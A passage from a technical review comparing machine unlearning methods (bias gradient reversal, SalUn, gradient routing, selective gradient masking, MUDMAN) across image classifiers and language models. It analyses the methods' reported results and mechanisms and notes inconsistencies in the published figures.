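where α is now the size of the trial step. They then update the original parameters θ to minimise L_r(θ) + L_f(θ′). For a small trial step,

L_f(θ′) ≈ L_f(θ) − α∇L_f(θ)·∇L_r(θ)

The last term lowers the total when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training therefore favours parameters where a step that helps retention also helps forgetting. In the experiments, α = 0.01 worked best, and much larger values made training unstable.

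Patel and Qiu report average gaps over a similar set of four scores. They compare their method with SalUn, which updates only selected weights, and Scissor Hands, which projects conflicting gradients. The face dataset covers 307 people, each treated as a class.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SalUn | Scissor Hands | Patel and Qiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 4.42 | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
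| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 7.20 | 2.18 | 3.29 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 17.68 | 10.45 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 24.20 | 8.54 | 15.08 | 8.07 |
| Faces, 10% of people | 35.56 | 2.93 | 2.82 | 0.10 |
| Faces, 50% of people | 49.46 | 14.45 | 2.01 | 0.95 |

Patel and Qiu's method has the smallest gap in five of the six tests. SalUn does better on CIFAR-10 with half the data forgotten, although Patel and Qiu write that their method consistently has the smallest gap at 50%. The face results are the most relevant to class unlearning. With 10% of the people forgotten, the model misclassified all their pictures and scored 86.61% on the test set, compared with 87.02% for a retrained model.

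Neither paper tested selective reversal of an output bias, so these numbers don't measure how much the remedies would help there. Projection would have nothing to remove for the forgotten class's bias, because forget and retain examples both lower it already. It could help with the retained classes' biases, which forget examples lower and retain examples have to raise again.

It also matters which parameters' gradients are projected together. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) projects the forget gradient separately in each module of a language model, so a conflict in one module does not alter the update in another. A similar scheme for a classifier could project the gradients of the head's weights and biases separately.

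Projection cannot remove every conflict. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that along directions where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly, any small update that improves one goal worsens the other. Projection avoids harming the retained classes by giving up the forgetting that those directions would have provided. If the network's features for cats and dogs differ only slightly, projection may leave little to change without affecting both classes.

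## What did the direct test of bias reversal find?

Zheng and colleagues ran the same unlearning procedure with and without reversing the forgotten class's bias gradient. Both versions brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept almost the same accuracy on the retained classes. The main difference was that the forgotten class's bias ended below those of the retained classes without the reversal, and close to them with it. The researchers see this as the benefit of the reversal, because an unusually low bias lets anyone who inspects the model see which class its developer removed.

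### Forgetting by subtraction

Zheng and colleagues first tested BiasShift, the edit that only subtracts a constant β from a forgotten class's bias. They used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. On each dataset, they tested forgetting one class and forgetting three. In all six settings, forget accuracy fell to exactly zero and retain accuracy rose slightly.

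The edit took at most 0.03 seconds, not counting the time to load the model. Retraining took about 33 minutes on CIFAR-10 and more than four hours on Tiny-ImageNet. BiasShift therefore looks excellent on accuracy and speed.

A month earlier, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) had varied the forgotten class's bias in a five-layer network in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, and found that this alone could greatly reduce forget accuracy. They also tested logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity whenever the model makes a prediction. This is BiasShift with an unlimited β. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs that each forgot one class, masking gave a retain accuracy of 86.82%, higher than the retrained model's 85.96% and the original model's 84.80%.

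However, anyone who can read the classifier's biases can easily detect BiasShift and identify the forgotten class. After the edit on CIFAR-10, that class's bias is about 15 below the average of the other nine, which differ from one another by small fractions of 1. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed two other methods that avoid such a low bias.

### Two stages, with and without the reversal

The first method, two-stage bias reversal, trains only the classification head. It begins with a short reversal stage on the forget set, which Zheng and colleagues call "destroy", followed by ordinary training on the retain set, which they call "repair".

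To isolate the effect of the reversal, they also ran TS-BGM, a version with the same two stages but ordinary gradients in both. Its "destroy" stage trains the model further on the class it should forget, which should make the model recognise that class better. TS-BGM still ended with a forget accuracy of zero in every setting, so in that version the forgetting must happen during repair, when the head trains only on other classes.

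Head-only fine-tuning, another method they tested, skips the first stage and trains the head on the retain set from the start. It also reached zero on CIFAR-10, but took 69 seconds for one class, compared with 10 for TS-BGM. The first stage may speed up forgetting by making the model overpredict the forgotten class on retained pictures, so that repair starts with larger gradients. Zheng and colleagues may also have run head-only fine-tuning for more epochs, but they do not list the number.

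### A floor under the bias

The second method, lower-bound hinge regularisation (LB-HR), trains on the retain set and penalises a forgotten class's bias if it falls below a chosen floor, b_min:

L = L_CE + λ Σ_c [max(0, b_min − b_c)]²

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers the forgotten classes. The penalty is zero while b_c is above the floor. Below it, the penalty pushes the bias up with a force of 2λ(b_min − b_c), while the retain examples keep pushing it down by the average probability p_c that they give the class. The two forces balance at

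b_c = b_min − p_c/(2λ)

For example, with λ = 1 and an average p_c of 0.01, the bias settles 0.005 below the floor. The floor therefore limits how much the bias can contribute to forgetting, and the rest must come from changes to the head's weights.

The results suggest that the floor works as intended and holds the forgotten classes' biases at a common value. When the model forgot three classes, the median and the minimum of their biases were the same distance from the lowest retained bias on all three datasets, to the precision of the reported scores.

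### Accuracy and time

The table shows test accuracy on the retained classes. The number after each dataset is the number of forgotten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 | CIFAR-10, 3 | CIFAR-100, 1 | CIFAR-100, 3 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53% | 96.20% | 76.49% | 77.41% | 65.18% | 65.06% |
| Retrained | 95.67% | 97.22% | 77.18% | 78.01% | 66.36% | 66.73% |
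| BiasShift | 96.14% | 97.21% | 76.56% | 77.73% | 65.26% | 65.42% |
| Head-only fine-tuning | 95.98% | 95.98% | 75.16% | 76.11% | 63.71% | 63.85% |
| Two stages, no reversal | 95.96% | 96.65% | 76.67% | 77.78% | 64.90% | 64.57% |
| Two stages, bias reversed | 96.70% | 96.70% | 76.67% | 77.78% | 64.90% | 64.57% |
| LB-HR | 95.89% | 97.11% | 76.45% | 77.81% | 65.37% | 65.32% |

Every unlearning method in the table reached a forget accuracy of zero in all six settings, except head-only fine-tuning, which had 1% in one setting and 2% in another. On retained classes, two-stage bias reversal did better than head-only fine-tuning in all six settings but better than BiasShift in only three.

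On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the two-stage method has exactly the same accuracy with and without the reversal. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 test images with one class removed, so one more or one fewer correct prediction would change the accuracy by 0.01 points. Two heads trained in different ways usually disagree on at least a few images. The match could still be real if the reversal changed little apart from the forgotten class's bias, because that bias hardly affects the other predictions once the class has a very low logit.

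The only sizeable gain is 0.74 points, on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, and a copying error could account for all of it. The reversed version scores 96.70% both with one forgotten class and with three, even though the two figures come from different sets of test images. It also takes the same time on Tiny-ImageNet in both cases, 32.86 seconds. These repeats may be coincidences.

The two-stage method took 11 seconds to unlearn one CIFAR-10 class with the reversal, while LB-HR took 40, fine-tuning the whole network took 204 and retraining took 1,972. It took 10 seconds without the reversal, so the speed comes from training only the head for a short time.

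### Three scores for the bias

Since accuracy hardly distinguishes the versions, the case for the reversal rests on three scores that Zheng and colleagues designed. Let b_V stand for the biases of the forgotten classes and b_R for those of the retained classes, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). As percentages, the scores are:

- Bias Stability Coefficient: BSC = 100 / (1 + |mean(b_V) − mean(b_R)|)
- Median Bias Gap: MBG = 100 σ(median(b_V) − min(b_R))
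- Minimal Bias Score: MBS = 100 σ(min(b_V) − min(b_R))

BSC is 100 when the two averages are equal and falls as they move apart in either direction. MBG and MBS are 50 when the forgotten classes' median or minimum bias equals the lowest retained bias, and above 50 when it exceeds the lowest retained bias. With one forgotten class, MBG and MBS are identical. Zheng and colleagues treat higher values of all three as generally better.

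On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, the reversal raised BSC from 86.39 to 97.22 and MBG from 46.39 to 51.05. It raised all three scores in every setting, which makes this the most consistent result in the study.

The scores are easier to interpret as differences between biases. Solving the BSC formula for the gap between the two averages gives 100/BSC − 1.

| Setting | Original | Retrained | Two stages, no reversal | Two stages, bias reversed | LB-HR |
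|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 0.030 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 0.006 | 0.188 | 0.293 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 classes | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.077 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 3 classes | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

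None of these gaps is large enough to stop the predictions by itself. SCRUB had the largest gap of any trained method on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, and that gap, 0.64, is only enough to roughly halve the odds.

The sizes of the gaps suggest that the trained methods, like retraining, worked mainly through weights or features, although Zheng and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign that a method depends on suppressing the forgotten class's bias. Hatami and colleagues found direct evidence that their own method also works mainly through weights or features. It removes directions associated with the forgotten class from the weights of each layer and does not change the biases. When they changed the output biases to match the shift in a retrained network, neither retain nor forget accuracy changed.

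### Is a higher score better?

If the aim is to resemble a retrained model, the best BSC is the one closest to the retrained model's, not the highest. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, the retrained model has a BSC of 86.29 and the original model, which has forgotten nothing, has 97.09. Two-stage bias reversal scores 97.22. Its score is closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's in all six settings, and the same is true of MBG and MBS.

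The version without the reversal matches the retrained model almost exactly in that first setting, with a BSC of 86.39. It is also closer than the reversed version when the model forgets three CIFAR-10 classes. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, however, it lowers the bias several times further than retraining does, and the reversed version is closer. LB-HR is closer to the retrained model than the reversed version is in all six settings, although Zheng and colleagues emphasise how far it stays from extreme values rather than how close it comes to retraining.

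A high bias score can mean that the model forgot a class without lowering its bias, but it can also mean that the model only partly forgot the class. SSD, the method that shrinks parameters important to the forget set, has the highest BSC in every setting. On CIFAR-10 it scores 99.50 for one forgotten class and 99.66 for three, but the model still recognises 38.76% and 28.26% of the forgotten pictures. SSD also lowers retain accuracy to 85.24% and 76.18%.

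Hatami and colleagues report a strong bias shift in their retrained network too. They write that a large negative bias does not by itself show successful unlearning, "nor is it necessarily harmful to network function." It would be better to report how far the scores are from those of a retrained model. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) compare each unlearned model in this way with one retrained without the same class. They use a different score, which measures how far updating only the head can restore a forgotten class.

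High scores make more sense if the aim is secrecy. A developer who wants to hide which class a model has forgotten may prefer a bias close to the others, even if a retrained model would have a lower one. But BSC ignores how widely the retained biases are spread, and a gap is more conspicuous when they are close together. In the retrained CIFAR-10 model, the forgotten class's bias is 0.159 below the retained average, while the lowest retained bias is only about 0.019 below it. The forgotten class clearly stands out, at about eight times the distance from the average, yet BSC is still 86. The outlier is also hard to see in MBG, because σ is so flat near zero that a bias 0.14 below the lowest retained one still scores 46.5.

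The forgotten class can also have the lowest bias despite a high BSC score. LB-HR scores 97.01 on BSC for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but its MBG of 49.68 means that the class's bias is about 0.013 below that of every retained class. Someone could therefore correctly identify the forgotten class by picking the one with the lowest bias.

The scores are also easy to satisfy without removing anything from the features. In LB-HR, the developer's choice of floor largely determines the result. A developer could even reproduce BiasShift in the weights. If μ is the average feature vector, replacing the forgotten class's weight vector with

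w_c − βμ/‖μ‖²

lowers its logit by β on average across the data, just as BiasShift does. The effect varies between pictures, but none of the biases change, so all three scores stay exactly where they were in the original model.

### Testing the explanation for the higher bias

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why the reversal should prevent a large gap. First, the biases of the forgotten and retained classes all fall during the destroy stage. Second, this stage weakens the model's confidence in the forgotten class, so the class already has a low probability during repair and its bias falls less.

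The first reason does not work for a single forgotten class. The retained biases together fall by as much as the forgotten one, but in CIFAR-10 that fall is spread over nine classes. If the forgotten class's bias falls by 0.09, the others fall by 0.01 on average, so the forgotten bias falls by 0.08 relative to them. Without the reversal, it would rise by 0.09, or 0.10 relative to the others. The reversed version therefore starts repair with the lower relative bias, and repair lowers it further. It should end lower than the unreversed version, but in the experiments it ended higher.

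The second reason leaves out the head's weights. Their ordinary steps in the destroy stage would usually outweigh the reversed bias and make the model more confident about pictures of the forgotten class. But repair uses retained pictures, and confidence in the forgotten class could still fall on retained pictures whose features overlap little with those of the forget examples. The study does not report feature lengths or overlaps, so readers can't check whether this happened.

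The published scores allow an estimate of what happened during repair, assuming plain gradient descent, no weight decay and the same learning rate in both versions. In the CIFAR-10 test with one class, BiasShift subtracted 15 from the forgotten class's bias, which left it 14.97 below the average bias of the retained classes. It therefore started about 0.03 above that average.

- Without the reversal, the bias ended 0.158 below the retained average. Ordinary steps keep the sum of all the biases constant, so a relative drop of 0.19 means that the forgotten bias itself fell by about 0.17. The destroy stage had raised it, so repair must have lowered it by at least 0.17.
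- With the reversal, both stages lower the bias relative to the average, and it ended 0.029 above or below that average. Even if it ended below, the relative drop was at most 0.059 over the two stages, so repair can have lowered the bias itself by no more than 0.053.

Each repair step lowers the bias by the learning rate times the forgotten class's predicted probability. Over the whole repair stage, the reversed version must therefore have given the class less than a third as much probability as the unreversed version. This supports the claim that the class is less probable during repair, but does not explain why.

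One possible mechanism is a rebound, though this is an inference and the study did not measure it. Without the reversal, the destroy stage raises the forgotten class's bias, which makes the class more probable for every picture. During repair, the model then gives the class too much probability on retained pictures, and the resulting gradients push the class's bias down sharply. With the reversal, the bias doesn't give the class this boost, so repair has less to correct.

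A rebound would work in the right direction, but under plain gradient descent it would be too weak to explain the scores. By the same estimate, the reversed bias fell by at most 0.066 in the destroy stage. The unreversed bias probably rose by no more than that, because an ordinary step on the bias helps the model become confident sooner, which shrinks the later steps. The two biases would then differ by at most about 0.13 when repair began. A difference of that size changes the class's odds by around 14%, whereas the scores imply at least a threefold difference in probability.

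The rebound also does not explain why the reversed bias ended higher. If only the bias were trained, in small steps, the version that began repair with the lower bias would also finish with the lower bias.

Some other difference between the two versions probably contributed. They may have used different learning rates, or changes in the weights may have affected the biases in ways that this estimate misses. The reversal may also have stayed on during repair, although the paper describes repair as ordinary training. In that case, the forgotten class's bias would have fallen in the first stage and risen in the second. If the two movements were of similar size, the bias would have ended close to where it began, as it did in all six settings. The published code should show whether the reversal is switched off during repair, and a record of the bias after each stage would show which way it moved.

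### Missing details and inconsistencies

Zheng and colleagues do not report the learning rates, the optimiser or the number of epochs in each stage. They also omit the floor and penalty strength for LB-HR. These settings matter because the reversed bias has no natural stopping point in the destroy stage, and the result depends on how far it moves before repair begins.

The paper also does not report accuracy between the two stages, so there is no direct evidence that the destroy stage weakens recognition of the forgotten class. A third version that froze the forgotten class's bias at its original value throughout would have been a useful comparison. It might score as well as the reversed version, which would make the reversal unnecessary.

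Zheng and colleagues report one figure per setting and mention no repeated runs, random seeds or error ranges. Hatami and colleagues averaged their single-class results over five different forgotten classes. A bias gap of 0.03 or 0.1 could depend on which class the model forgets, particularly on CIFAR-10, where the original biases already differ by a few hundredths. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison between the reversed and unreversed versions.

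Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper lists shifts of 10 and 15 for BiasShift on Tiny-ImageNet, but the BSC of 3.84 in both settings implies a shift of about 25. For CIFAR-100 with three forgotten classes, it gives the original model's retain and forget accuracy as 76.00% and 77.41% in one place and as 77.41% and 70.33% in another. SSD's forget accuracy of 38.76% cannot come from a single test on one CIFAR-10 class, because each class has 1,000 test images and 38.76% of them would be 387.6 images.

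## What happens when reversal goes beyond the output biases?

An output bias is easy to select because the network's design ties it to one class. Weights inside the network aren't assigned to classes in this way. For example, a weight that helps detect fur affects the logits for cats, dogs and horses. Before reversing gradients for these weights, a developer must decide which ones to treat as belonging to the cat class. The developer can either measure which weights matter to the class after training or reserve part of the network for it before training.

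### Selecting weights by gradient size

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, select weights by the size of their gradients. They calculate the gradient of the forget loss L_f once, on the original model, and set

m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

Unlearning can change weight i only if m_i = 1. Fan and colleagues set the threshold γ to the median, so half of the weights stay frozen.

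This mask determines which weights change, but not the direction of the change. By default, SalUn trains the selected weights on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set, so it does not reverse any gradients. Fan and colleagues also tried combining the mask with gradient ascent.

In the main test of SalUn, a ResNet-18 unlearned a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Averaged over four scores, SalUn's gap from a retrained model was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 7.15 for random labels without the mask. Nearly all of the improvement came from the membership-inference attack score, which was 37.36% with random labels alone, 14.39% with SalUn and 12.88% for the retrained model. When the forget set was half of the data, SalUn was again much closer to the retrained model on this score, but its accuracy on the retain set was 94.28%, compared with 99.55% without the mask.

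The choice of weights seems to matter. In an image generator, a random mask produced noisy pictures and lowered the quality of images from the classes the model was supposed to keep.

In the classification head, gradient size is a reliable guide. On forget examples, the gradient on the forgotten class's bias is as large as the gradients on all the other biases combined, so the mask would pick it out first. Deeper in the network, gradient size can be misleading. Suppose training has reached a point where the gradient of the total loss is zero. With n_f forget examples and n_r retain examples,

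n_f ∇L_f + n_r ∇L_r = 0

If training reached a point where the forget and retain gradients were exactly opposite, ranking the weights by the size of either gradient would give the same order, so the mask would also select the weights that most affect the retain loss. Real networks don't reach that point. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, for example, measured forget and retain gradients that pointed in similar directions. Still, a large forget gradient does not show that a weight matters only for the forgotten class.

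### Estimating importance

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried other ways to choose which weights to target for unlearning in language models. They deleted neurons that were active on the forget set but quiet on the retain set. They also scored each weight by multiplying the activations before and after it, then deleted the highest-scoring weights. Deleting individual weights worked far better than deleting whole neurons, but not as well as following gradients.

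Another experiment limited updates to the weights whose changes would harm performance most on the forget set and least on the retain set. The best results came from changing about half of the weights, the same share as SalUn's default.

The importance of each weight also changes during unlearning. Sondej and colleagues tried selecting the relevant weights once, using the original model, and then modifying the same ones throughout. At first this worked about as well as their full method, but later the selection became outdated. SalUn's mask also comes from the original model, so it could have the same problem.

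*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found a similar difficulty when fine-tuning language models. It selected the components that mattered most for an arithmetic task, froze the rest and varied the number selected. Performance peaked at 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total, so the best selections barely narrowed the set. Smaller selections left out components that became useful later in training.

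### Reserving neurons before training

Cloud and colleagues avoid this search by deciding in advance where the model will store the unwanted knowledge. In their children's-story experiment, they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 400,000 stories. It had eight layers and 28 million parameters. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or a plural of these, about a fifth of the data. The experiment had three steps.

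1. **Expand.** Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to the MLPs of the first five layers.
2. **Route.** They trained the model from scratch on all the stories. For tree-related tokens in forget stories, the added neurons received the ordinary gradient, while the original neurons in those five layers received the gradient multiplied by a number as low as −0.75.
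3. **Ablate.** They deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage, usually for no more than two steps.

The multiplier depends on how much more often a token appears in forget stories than in retain stories. Cloud and colleagues give each token a score w between 0 and 1, which blends the two extremes:

multiplier = w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−0.75)

| Token | Score w | Multiplier for the original neurons |
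|---|---|---|
| tree | 0.000 | −0.75 |
| bird | 0.585 | 0.27 |
| flew | 0.810 | 0.67 |
| find | 0.912 | 0.85 |
| fish | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The multiplier is negative only when w is below about 0.43. Of the twenty common tokens whose scores Cloud and colleagues list, just "tree" meets this condition. For words such as "bird", the original neurons still learn in the ordinary direction, but more slowly.

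### Which weights the reversal reaches

Cloud and colleagues change the gradient at the output of each neuron. If a is the output and m is the multiplier, the code replaces a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks gradients. The two terms add up to a, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the gradient passing back through the neuron is multiplied by m. With m = −0.75, this is a gradient reversal layer for one neuron and one token.

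The reversal happens at the neuron's output, so it affects the weights leading into the neuron but not those leading out of it. On the word "tree", updates to the incoming weights therefore increase the loss, while updates to the outgoing weights reduce it. The reversal stage of Zheng and colleagues' method has a similar conflict, because it trains the head's weights to recognise a class while lowering its bias.

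When several layers use the reversal, a gradient that passes back through two reversed neurons is multiplied by (−0.75)², or about 0.56, which restores its ordinary direction. Gradients can also bypass the MLPs through other connections. The weights in the earliest layers therefore receive a mixture of reversed and ordinary gradients, in proportions that depend on the network.

Cloud and colleagues suspected an "internal tug of war", in which the original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely and the added neurons learn to make it more likely. Deleting the added neurons would then leave a model that suppresses the word but still has the knowledge behind it. Their preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Simple suppression would have raised the loss most on the routed tokens. Instead, compared with a model that never saw the forget stories, the routed model had a lower loss on the routed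 tokens and a higher loss on the other tokens in those stories.

### Forgetting with incomplete labels

Gradient routing needs training from scratch, so a developer could instead leave the forget stories out of the training data, which works better if the labels are perfect. But they may not find all the unwanted text, so Cloud and colleagues also labelled only part of the forget set and treated the rest as ordinary data.

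They measured how much the forget loss rose after unlearning, and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 forget stories. They compared gradient routing with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled forget stories, and with RMU, which fine-tunes an already trained model to scramble its internal representations of the forget data.

With incomplete labels, gradient routing beat data filtering both before and after retraining. With complete labels, RMU produced the highest loss before retraining, but retraining reversed most of that increase, and data filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing resisted retraining about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage gradient routing had done to the model. Combining gradient routing with RMU worked better than either alone.

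Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage with incomplete labels to what they call absorption. The added neurons learn about trees from the labelled stories and stay active when the model processes the unlabelled ones. Because the added neurons already help to predict the unlabelled stories, the original neurons have less to learn from them. Deleting the added neurons then removes knowledge from both kinds of story. For comparison, they also used a separate set of neurons for labelled forget stories and switched it off for everything else. This method removed the knowledge only when every forget story had a label.

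Routing raises the loss on the retain set, and the increase grows with the amount of data that the developer routes. Samples from a larger version of the experiment show the damage. Given an opening about an oak tree, a model trained without the forget stories wrote fluently but treated the tree as a person called Bob who went shopping for thread. The routed model had forgotten about trees, but unlike the model trained without those stories, it wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy."

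### Does the minus sign matter?

Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same added neurons, deletion and fine-tuning but no routing. Deleting its added neurons made almost no difference, so the routing was responsible for the forgetting. But the experiment does not show whether reversing the gradient with a weight of −0.75 works better than blocking it with a weight of zero.

Their other experiments suggest that blocking is often enough. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The multiplier for the original neurons was −5 × 10⁻⁸, which is practically zero. After deleting the neurons and fine-tuning on general text, they retrained the model on two virology examples. The loss on virology text was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. When they excluded the 20 routed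 tokens, the virology loss was still 0.171 above its original level, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

The gap partly reflects how they retrained the model. They trained it for 32 steps on general text, with 128 passages per step, but for only 20 steps on the same two virology examples. More virology text might have closed the gap.

Cloud and colleagues also blocked gradients, rather than reversing them, when training a ResNet-34 image classifier on CIFAR-100. They routed each half of the classes to a different half of the network's features. The classes separated clearly, but overall accuracy fell significantly. Preliminary checks suggested that routing caused both effects.

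In a test with handwritten digits, blocking removed more information about the unwanted digits from the features than leaving out their data did. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, was trained only on the digits 5 to 9. A decoder could still reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 from its compressed features with an average error of 0.08, the same as for 5 to 9. With routing and a penalty that encouraged sparse features, the error for 0 to 4 rose to 0.32. Much of this increase came from the penalty, since training only on 5 to 9 with a weaker version of it already raised the error to 0.27.

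### Blocking gradients at the parameters

Selective gradient masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues, sets all the gradients it masks to zero instead of reversing them. Their Wikipedia experiment targeted biology in a model with 254 million parameters. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

The researchers updated only the reserved parameters when training on articles labelled as biology. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model would learn to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

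Another experiment tested incomplete labels on a smaller model, which was trained on stories in English and Spanish before its Spanish was removed. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have with data filtering. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

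Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence of absorption. When they gave the finished model Spanish text without blocking any gradients, the reserved parameters received much larger gradients, relative to their size, than the other parameters.

Each loss for the Wikipedia model was expressed as the amount of computing an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model could do equally well with 1% of the computing. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

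| Knowledge | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because more of their training covered those subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, but it made general learning slightly less efficient.

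The removal also resisted retraining. The RMU model recovered its original performance on biology after 50 steps, the weakly filtered model after 325, and the masked and strictly filtered models after 350. But some of the knowledge may have been easier to recover from the masked model. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general subjects, the masked model relearned biology faster at first, although the two later converged.

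Before measuring any of these losses, Shilov and colleagues trained a new set of output biases, one for each token in the vocabulary, so that a model wouldn't appear to have forgotten a subject merely because its outputs made the relevant words extremely unlikely. The same check would be useful for the classifiers Zheng and colleagues studied. BiasShift, which only lowers an output bias, would probably fail it, because the new bias could cancel the change.

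Selective gradient masking caused more forgetting and less damage than a version of gradient routing. But that version also used zeros, so the comparison does not test the −0.75 either.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to a model with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and one with 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Earlier work had used at most 5 billion. The method routes unwanted behaviour to an adapter, a small set of added weights, and then removes the adapter.

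### Reversing only where the retain set agrees

Sondej and colleagues start from a finished language model and do use gradient ascent, but they cancel much of each update. Their rule, called disruption masking, keeps the update to a weight only if it should also lower the retain loss. One round of their method, MUDMAN, works as follows:

r ← μr + (1 − μ)∇L_r

θ ← θ − η_r r

g ← −∇L_f, calculated on a copy of the model and scaled to length 1

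g_i ← 0 wherever g_i and r_i have different signs

θ ← θ − ηg

Here r is a running average of the retain gradients, μ controls how slowly it changes, and η_r and η are the learning rates for retaining and forgetting. After the masking step, every remaining entry of g has the same sign as the matching entry of r. To first order, the last step therefore changes the retain loss by −η Σ|g_i||r_i|, which can't be positive. However, the running average can be out of date and the steps are not infinitely small, so the retain loss can still increase.

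Disruption masking is stricter than projecting conflicting gradients. Suppose the forget update would move two weights by (2, −3), while the retain set would move them by (1, 1). Projection changes the forget update to (2.5, −2.5), which leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order but still moves the second weight opposite to the retain update. Disruption masking zeroes the second component, where the signs conflict, and the resulting update of (2, 0) lowers the retain loss. Sondej and colleagues tried a projection method, A-GEM, and found that it helped less.

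The signs agreed for about half of the weights, as they would if the two gradients were unrelated.

Sondej and colleagues use the copy of the model to address a different problem. They think ordinary unlearning soon switches off the neurons that hold the unwanted knowledge, after which gradients can no longer reach them. They therefore train the copy on the forget set, which switches those neurons back on, and use its reversed gradients to change the main model. They periodically replace the copy with a fresh one.

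They also change only the weights that feed into the MLP neurons, usually those that control whether a neuron switches on. Changing these weights worked best in their tests, while changing other parts of the network was more likely to damage general performance. Gradient routing's reversal also acts on incoming weights, but Cloud and colleagues chose to target MLP neurons because of earlier evidence that these neurons store facts.

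### How well disruption masking works

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three language models with 14 million to about a billion parameters. The models had to forget either how to write Python code or what they had learned from texts on molecular biology. For each method, the researchers ran hundreds of automated trials to find the settings that produced the most forgetting after a fixed amount of retraining. They rejected any trial in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05.

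The MUDMAN paper reports that its method beat TAR, the best earlier method tested, by 40%. Disruption masking accounted for most of the difference. Removing the copy or the gradient scaling sometimes had little effect, although in one test without scaling, the forget loss after retraining was 4.80 instead of 8.51. The comparison left out TAR's first stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations, so it does not show how MUDMAN compares with the complete method.

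MUDMAN was less impressive on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Without unlearning, the billion-parameter model answered 43.5% of the questions correctly after retraining, compared with 25% for guessing. MUDMAN lowered this score, but a commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, the team's own account of the project, called the result surprisingly weak. A team member agreed that the drop was "underwhelming" and blamed it partly on the forget set, which overlapped little with the questions. The team member also described a newer technique that removes irrelevant parts of the activations before calculating the gradients. It lowered the score from 40% to 28%.

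The team also found that training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The training seemed to be erasing the meaning of the word "capital" in that context. It is hard to remove only one fact or class when the same weights are used for several.

Sondej and colleagues did not test image classifiers, but the effect of their rule on a classification head can be worked out from the softmax formulas. With a single forgotten class f, ascent on forget examples and ordinary training on retain examples both lower b_f, so the signs always agree and the mask keeps the update. The final features of a ResNet are never negative, so the same is true of every entry in the class's weight vector w_f. The rule would therefore reverse the gradients of the forgotten class's weights and bias together, which avoids the conflict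 in bias-only reversal. Ascent would also raise the biases of the retained classes, but the mask would allow this only where training on the retain set also raised them.

### What each method changes

The table shows what happens to the parameters when each method trains on forget data.

| Method | When it starts | Reversed | Blocked or frozen | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage bias reversal | After training | Forgotten class's output bias | Feature extractor | Rest of the head |
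| SalUn | After training | None | Half of the weights | Other half, with random labels |
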